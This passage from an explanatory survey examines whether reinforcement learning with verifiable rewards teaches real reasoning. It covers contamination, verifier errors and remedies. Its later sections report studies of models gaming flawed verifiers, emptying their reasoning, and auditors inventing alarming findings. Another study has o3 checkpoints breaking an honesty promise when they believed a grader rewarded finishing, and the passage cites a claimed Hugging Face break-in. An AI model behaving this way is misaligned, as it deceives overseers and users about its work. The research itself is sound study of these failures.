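Another explanation is contamination, meaning that test problems appeared in the model's training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in a 500-problem MATH test, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards produced stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math's developers also acknowledged possible contamination because MATH's training and test problems are so similar.

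A model that recalls a problem's wording may not remember its answer. If it does remember the answer, contamination distorts the evidence on both sides of the dispute. Better recall after training can look like better reasoning, and answers that the base model recalls only once in many attempts can raise its pass@256 and make its abilities look broader than they are.

### Training on a single problem

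Training on a single problem raised a model's test score by up to 8 points in the experiments described earlier, although one problem can't teach a model much mathematics. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also splits the test problems by how often the base model solved them. Accuracy was zero after every run on the problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, so the improvement came only from problems it could already solve some of the time.

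Format may account for part of gains like these, because one problem is enough to teach a model where to put its answer. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if a boxed expression anywhere in it matched the reference answer. This rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, so stricter scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong.

### Equal scores, different potential

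In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to study when a model becomes ready to improve. They took checkpoints (saved versions) of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from pre-training, which used mostly web text, and from mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen, task-focused data. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps of reinforcement learning with either correct or random rewards, and tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorized.

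Two checkpoints both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning with correct rewards. The best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. A model's current score can therefore be far below what training could bring out.

The table shows average gains at three points in OLMo-2's development.

| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
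|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | Not given here | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training (3.9 trillion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early mid-training (5 billion more tokens) | 13.5% | Not given here | 26.8 points |

Random rewards produced large gains only from mid-training on, and even then not reliably. At the early mid-training checkpoint, four of eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these four account for most of the average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints.

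Many of the main comparisons in Mao and colleagues use the best run from each checkpoint, which makes random rewards look more effective than they usually are. They also ran each of the three checkpoints above four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones, which gave random rewards more chances at a high score. Choosing a run by its test score also brings in some information about which answers are right, which the random rewards themselves don't contain. The averages avoid this problem because they don't involve choosing a run.

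In one of two further experiments with random rewards, Mao and colleagues trained the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the mid-training model, the older checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the newer one gained 13.7. Since the training data and rewards were identical, the difference in gains must come from the models.

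In the other experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem step by step, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so training must have changed how it used arithmetic it already knew. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing the next token. They didn't measure pass@k, which would help test that explanation.

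### Evidence from inside the models

Test scores can't show whether training has changed the calculations inside a model. Du and colleagues looked for such changes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all its later checkpoints so that each feature had the same meaning in every checkpoint.

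Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning substantially changed only about ten features in the late layer they studied most closely. It strengthened features for arithmetic operators, mathematical notation and breaks between steps, and weakened some for the objects and units in the problem. They then added the strengthened features directly to the base model's activity, without training it. The share of answers correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The share of answers correct in any format changed much less. In this short run, most of the measured gain came from presenting answers in a format the verifier could parse.

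They also took 29 GSM8K problems that a different Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and sampled the base model 64 times on them. It solved each problem at least once, in agreement with Yue and colleagues. But Du and colleagues also found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal sharply reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics. Adding these features to the base model recovered little of the gain from training. Better reasoning may depend on a sequence of calculations that can't be reproduced by strengthening a fixed set of features.

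In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes during training in how a model represents mistakes. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct GSM8K solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the internal activity of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for one type of error scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. Results for two other types of error were equally flat. Another probe scored 0.93 at telling early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

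Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its reasoning. However, their first checkpoint comes from step 200, so they couldn't observe earlier changes. In experiments by Du and colleagues, about 86% of feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. The OLMo model's pass@1 also improved by only 3.3 points, so there was little change in reasoning to find. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three of the 128 problems tested, so this model shows no sign of diversity collapse.

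*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives evidence that RLVR can affect more than formatting. It uses an autoencoder to track reasoning across a whole response, and finds that the changes depend on the difficulty of the training problems. Easy problems strengthened features for basic calculation and direct answers and weakened those for deliberate reasoning. Medium problems strengthened features for both calculation and multi-step reasoning. Hard problems activated reasoning features, but helped only when the model found successful solutions. A strengthened feature isn't necessarily new, however, since the base model may already have used it, but less often.

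### Controls for a claim of learned reasoning

A higher test score after RLVR has several possible explanations besides better reasoning, and each calls for its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The base model could already solve the problems, but rarely | Sample both models many times and compare the number of successes on each problem |
| The trained model presents its answers better | Score both models with a rule that ignores format, and show the base model examples of the format |
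| The model remembers the test | Use newly generated problems or ones written after the model's training data ends |
| Any reinforcement learning would have helped | Train a copy with random rewards for the same number of steps |
| One run was lucky | Repeat the training and report the average as well as the best run |
| More attempts allow more guesses | Read the reasoning, or use tasks where a guess can't pass |
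| A teacher's solutions did the teaching | Train a copy on those solutions without reinforcement learning |

The controls work best together. Mao and colleagues used new problems, random rewards and repeated runs, but they didn't measure pass@k, so they can't tell whether training added a new ability or made an old one more reliable. Yue and colleagues measured pass@k and read the models' reasoning, but mostly on older benchmarks that some of the models may have already seen.

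The number of samples should also be large enough to support the claim. Showing with 95% confidence that a base model's pass rate on a problem is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. At the earlier prices per rollout, which include the cost of training, this would cost about 20 cents per problem for a small model like PocketRL's and $114 for one like R1-Zero. Researchers can afford the test for small models, but for large ones they may have to limit it to a few carefully chosen problems.

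## Wrong verdicts and unsound reasoning

Even a well-controlled experiment can mislead if the verifier makes mistakes. The verifier may accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Training reinforces whatever passes, so false positives reward wrong attempts and false negatives penalize correct ones. The verifier can also correctly accept an answer that the model reached through unsound reasoning.

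### How often verifiers are wrong

The false-positive rate, a, is the share of wrong responses that pass. The false-negative rate, b, is the share of correct responses that fail. Gupta and Joshi collect these measurements from earlier studies:

| Verifier | Tested on | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
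| AceMath-7B, a reward model | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak model judge with a list of criteria | Medical questions | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak model judge with a list of criteria | Science questions | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. They rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions, compared with 7% to 14% in mathematics.

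*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 2,000 human-labeled responses, half of them correct. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, judged 95.8% of them correctly. Math-Verify, a widely used answer matcher, judged 83.6% of numerical answers correctly but only 8.6% of answers in words. Rejecting every response would have scored 50%, so any answer Math-Verify couldn't parse was probably counted as an error.

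On a harder set of 1,000 responses, chosen because judges disagreed about them, GPT-4o scored highest, at 72.6%. Since 70.9% of those responses were wrong, a judge that rejected all of them would have done almost as well. Judges also depend heavily on the reference answer. Without it, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the easier set fell from 90.0% to 74.0%.

Researchers usually look for false positives in test suites by adding tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected. Only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger suite also rejected correct programs. On SWE-bench Verified, a search for loopholes found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure doesn't measure how often ordinary wrong repairs pass. Tests written by language models had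 the opposite fault, as 61.9% were defective and rejected a correct repair.

When problems are hard, even a verifier with a low false-positive rate can pass more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose the verifier passes 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the model solves a problem 1% of the time. Of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are correct and 90 of those pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 198 pass. So 69% of the rollouts that pass are wrong.

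### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the verifier's errors are random, so that they depend only on whether a response is correct. Let p be the probability that a rollout really is correct, which up to now has been the same as the pass rate. The expected reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

Because a and b are constants, the gradient of the expected reward is (1 − a − b)∇p. Random errors therefore shorten the gradient without changing its direction.

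For the model judge on MATH-500, a is 0.336 and b is 0.162, so the factor is 0.502. A model that is correct 40% of the time receives an average reward of 0.537, and one that is correct 50% of the time receives 0.587, so a 10-point improvement in accuracy adds only 0.05 to the average reward. Because the signal is half as strong and the noise is similar, measuring it takes about four times as many rollouts. If a and b add up to 1, verdicts carry no information about correctness, and if they add up to more than 1, training makes the model worse.

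The factor is exact when training only subtracts the group average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and false positives increase it on problems the model almost always fails. At a true success rate of 1%, this judge would shrink GRPO's average update to about 11% of its error-free size, not 50%. This may partly explain why false positives do more harm than false negatives in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming experiment with the factor fixed at 0.3. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives, 16.0 when most were false negatives and 20.8 without errors.

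Some models tolerate many random errors in the rewards. Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

Verifier errors that affect a whole group of rollouts do less damage than errors in individual verdicts. In one study, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered validation reward by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and the verifier passes all eight, every advantage is zero, as it would be with correct verdicts. If the verifier instead passes each wrong attempt with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that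 at least one passes, and if exactly one passes, its advantage is +2.65.

### Errors the model can learn to cause

The formula no longer applies when errors depend on something the model controls. Suppose a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of the model's responses contain it. The false-positive rate is about 1%, so the formula predicts almost no harm. But if responses without the phrase pass only 40% of the time, training makes the phrase more common. If each update multiplied the odds of using it by 1.1, more than half of all responses would contain it after 49 updates. Once nearly all responses contain the phrase, correct reasoning no longer increases the reward.

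This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test on arithmetic problems with deliberately flawed verifiers. With one flaw, the model ended up answering 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. With another, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model triggered the flaw at the start and how much doing so improved its chance of passing. The model didn't learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

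Unplanned flaws can have the same effect. In one run with a model judge, 94% of outputs became the same stock opening. In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty responses that the judge accepted. Models can also learn hacking from a teacher. Two of six models trained on a teacher's solutions, only 1.2% of which involved hacking, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

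Other loopholes stay harmless. Gaps in the MBPP tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on other problems, and the number of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. The model may have been unable to reliably tell which wrong programs the tests would miss. False negatives that depend on the response can be fairly harmless too, because a model can learn to avoid them, for example by using the answer format that the matcher accepts.

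### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training with a flawed verifier makes a model less accurate. Let r be the share of responses that pass and h the share of those passes that are wrong. They assume that every correct response passes, so the share of correct responses is r(1 − h). Over a small amount of training, it changes by

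(1 − h)Δr − rΔh

Correctness falls when the loss from a larger share of passes being wrong, rΔh, exceeds the gain from more passes, (1 − h)Δr. For example, if passes rise from 50% to 60% of responses while the wrong share of passes rises from 20% to 40%, the reward improves by 10 points but correct responses fall from 40% to 36%.

Two effects can increase h. First, wrong passes contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, so hacking can reinforce itself. Second, a change that favors correct responses over rejected ones may favor wrong passes even more. For example, if tests use only small inputs, practice with small inputs may improve the model's ability to write programs that handle only those inputs more than its ability to write general ones. This second effect can also reduce hacking, if the change favors correct responses more than wrong passes.

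In simulations, the outcome depended on the share of passes that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to transform strings of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. The conditions favored hacking, because the model had already been fine-tuned on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that passed the verifier. The experiment shows how a model can learn to exploit a verifier, but not how often this happens.

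### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't, in general, detect hacking from the training record alone, even though it includes every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. Suppose the same verifier is used in two cases. In one, every response that passes is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same record, and a program that uses only this record must raise the alarm equally often in both. For the same reason, the program can't reliably identify the wrong passes or guarantee to reduce them without also reducing correct ones.

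The proof shows that information about correctness has to come from somewhere other than the verifier. A careful reader may still notice hacking. For example, someone who knows algebra can see that a derivation is wrong, but their knowledge of algebra isn't in the record.

An audit determines whether a response that passed the verifier is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to calculate an update that makes the known errors less likely. They then remove any part of that update that would change how fast the pass rate grows. If the pass rate grows as before while wrong passes become rarer, correct passes must become more common.

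In the digit task, this correction raised accuracy to 97.2% with every pass audited and to 95.2% with a quarter audited. The mathematical guarantee, however, holds only if the audits cover every kind of wrong pass the model produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward.

Detecting errors by audit is much cheaper than correcting them. If 300 randomly chosen passes are all correct, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all passes are wrong. At one minute per audit and $25 an hour, those 300 audits cost $125. PocketRL's run had 64,000 rollouts. If half had passed and people had audited a quarter of those, the 8,000 audits would have cost about $3,300, compared with $4.71 for computing.

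### Comparing the remedies

No remedy in the survey by Gupta and Joshi has been shown to work against every kind of error.

| Remedy | Reported result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust updates for known error rates | 1.2 to 2.8 points better than an uncorrected answer matcher | Fails when wrong reference answers match the model's own mistakes |
| Ask a small judge to review rejections | 2.6 to 2.8 points better, for 6% more time per step | The judge may introduce false positives |
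| Train the judge on known exploits | Average false positives in a run fell from 655 to 42 | A new search found exploits that worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Repair the tests or the environment | In one set of agent tasks, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Only fixes the flaws that someone finds |
| Alternate with a trusted verifier | Prevented collapse when used every second step | The model kept trying the exploit |
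| Give less credit to rollouts whose internal activity resembles hacking | Hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of rollouts | Accuracy only rose from 1.2% to 12.0% |

The adjustment for known error rates follows from the formula for random errors. Replacing each reward R with (R − a)/(1 − a − b) makes the average reward 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. For the MATH-500 judge, a pass becomes 1.32 and a fail −0.67. GRPO's own scaling would cancel the adjustment, so it has to come after that scaling. The adjustment also adds more noise as 1 − a − b shrinks. When that factor is 0.1, the values for a pass and a fail differ by 10.

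Training with a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better model. One judge was far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A judge's average accuracy on old responses doesn't show whether the model can find the cases the judge gets wrong.

Penalizing suspicious responses can also backfire, because if a monitor catches only some hacks, the penalty can teach the model to use the others. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, which still trains the model on flagged responses but confines what it learns from them to a separate set of parameters. Developers delete those parameters after training. The monitor's verdict isn't part of the reward, so the model can't increase its reward by evading the monitor.

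In tests, deleting the parameters also removed some hacks that the monitor had missed. The reinforcement learning tests in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) used models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues caution that the monitors were simple, so the method has not been tested against the more varied hacks of larger models.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

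Even a perfect answer matcher rewards lucky guesses. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a four-option question 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. It passes 40% of the time, and half of its passes are guesses. If the answer is instead a three-digit number, guesses make up only 0.4% of its passes.

Training still favors sound reasoning if it passes the verifier more often than the alternatives, but not if a shortcut passes equally often. Gupta and Joshi describe an example from inductive logic, where the task is to find a general rule that explains a set of labeled examples. The verifier checked only whether the output gave the right labels. On up to 74% of hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule.

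Reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure two properties of a chain of thought:

- Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model uses it. They cut the chain off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full chain. The average difference is near zero if the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.
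- Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether someone else could follow it. They delete the answer from the chain and ask another model to solve the problem twice, once from the chain alone and once with the question as well. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Neither score measures whether the steps are correct. A chain can also score well on SR while leaving out some of the steps.

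When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with RLVR on 40 types of puzzle, CIR fell on 19 of them and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18, so cutting the reasoning short barely changed the answer on those puzzles. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

To check whether the reasoning was needed, Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models that wrote out their reasoning were on average 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. The results therefore don't show that reasoning is generally unnecessary. Many of these puzzles were simple enough for the model to learn without it, which is less likely for long competition problems.

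Fine-tuning the model on a few worked solutions before RLVR helped. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks with very low scores, using reasoning from o3-mini with the final answers left out. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 with no examples. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

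Adding CIR or SR to the reward improved both measures without any worked solutions, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could inflate SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. Step labels address the separate problem of whether each step is correct.

### Pass-or-fail rewards and confidence

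Under a pass-or-fail reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected reward. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is, so the model isn't penalized for claiming to be certain.

One reply is to score the confidence that the model states. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The reward becomes

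c − (s − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is highest, at p², when s = p. A model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, but −0.33 if it states 95%. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Without the separate reward for correctness, it could do just as well by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

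Another option is to penalize wrong answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

These formulas identify the best strategy, but they don't guarantee that training will find it. If the verifier makes random errors, the best stated confidence is the probability that the answer passes, a + (1 − a − b)p. For the MATH-500 judge, a model that was right 30% of the time would learn to state 49%. Rewarding confidence without checking the answer is worse. Gupta and Joshi report that in several studies, models trained on their own certainty eventually collapsed.

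Models can also learn to make unsupported claims when the task is an investigation. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to look for hidden behaviors in other models. They first rewarded it with a score for how concerning its findings were, and then with a pass or fail on models with a planted behavior. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations were more robust. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms low.

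### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that cheats on a test out of habit is hacking but not reward-seeking, while the reverse is true of a model that decides not to cheat because a grader would notice.

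Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore change what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

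Using two opposed preferences matters because, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them. To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please a developer's leadership. In a test on short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

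They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
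| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, although the trend varied between tests. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and the developer, the effect changed little. This is evidence that the rise wasn't just due to later models being better at applying what they learned from the documents. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to hack rewards increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

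The trend may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. The o3 result comes from a single training run and doesn't describe the released model, which also had safety training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. An earlier toy model of reward-seeking, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

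Training on varied tasks could favor general strategies over narrow tricks. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can benefit from at most 100 updates, while a strategy that works on all of them can benefit from all 10,000. The general strategy could therefore become more common than the trick even if it was much rarer at the start.

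Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers scale up reinforcement learning, and to be hard to remove. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalize. They also expect such models to behave worse when oversight is missing or flawed. Meinke, a co-author, thinks an incident in which models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face is an example, because training had presumably never rewarded that action. The break-in happened, but Meinke's claim that reward-seeking caused it is an interpretation.
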